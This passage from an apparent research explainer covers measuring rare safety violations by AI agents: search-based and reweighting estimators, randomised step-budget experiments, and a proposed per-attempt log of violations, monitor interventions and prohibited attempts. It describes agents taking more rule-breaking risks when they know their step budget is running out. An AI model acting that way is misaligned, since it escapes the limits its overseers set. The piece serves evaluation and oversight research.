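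BOA reduces the problem of rare events for a given starting point, and it gives a probability and a transcript that a person can check for each unsafe continuation it finds. It doesn't remove detection errors, because a search that favours branches the judge labels unsafe will also tend to find the judge's false positives. BOA also treats the environment's responses as fixed, whereas a real service may respond differently each time. The reported scores are hard to interpret as probabilities, because Lin, Suri and colleagues also describe them as the fraction of explored continuations that were safe. If the search explored unsafe branches more often, that fraction would overstate the risk.

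Another approach is to alter the model so that violations become common, then correct for the change. If a violation is a million times as likely under the altered model, each one counts as a millionth of a violation. Yang, Mittal and colleagues tested this on more than 300 kinds of event, some as rare as one in a billion, but only with small models (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026).

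### Assigning budgets at random

Bouke proposes a test that uses several step budgets and discloses each one to some agents but not others. It can show whether an agent is responding to the steps it has taken or the steps it has left. Researchers should assign the budgets at random, because they might otherwise give larger budgets to harder tasks. The table shows possible hazards at step 100 for runs with limits of 120 and 400 steps.

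| | 20 steps left | 300 steps left |
|---|---|---|
| Agent doesn't know the limit | 1% | 1% |
| Agent knows the limit | 3% | 1% |

Every run has lasted equally long, so the 3% suggests that agents take more risks when they know they are running out of steps. Researchers should set the limit at the start of the run, because an agent that learns of a new limit at step 100 may be reacting to the announcement.

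This design doesn't make violations more common. Researchers would need about 770 runs at risk in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between violation rates of 1% and 3%. Bouke also suggests using the results to predict the violation rate under a budget the researchers have not yet tested.

### One row for every attempt

The record Bouke proposes would make both experiments and ordinary runs more useful. It has one row per attempt, with attempts counted in whatever unit the study uses. These are its most important fields for estimating a hazard.

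| Field | What it allows researchers to do |
|---|---|
| Run, task, model and group | Calculate intervals by task or shared environment |
| Whether the task is possible within the rules | Estimate the hazard separately for impossible tasks |
| Budget, and whether the agent knows it | Judge whether the result might apply to another budget |
| Attempt number | Count the runs at risk at each point |
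| What happened | Distinguish a violation from completion, a safe stop or a monitor's intervention |
| Whether a prohibited attempt took effect | Separate the agent's attempts from the environment's permissions |
| Whether the agent tried to stop, and whether the software let it | Find safe stops that a software fault prevented |
| Whether the run was cut off by its budget | Treat it as censored instead of failed |

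With these fields, outsiders could work out which runs were still at risk at each attempt. The record doesn't correct a judge's mistakes, and results in different units would still be hard to compare. The record links to the original log but doesn't include a copy of the environment, so researchers who may want to resample a run later also have to save snapshots of the environment during the run.
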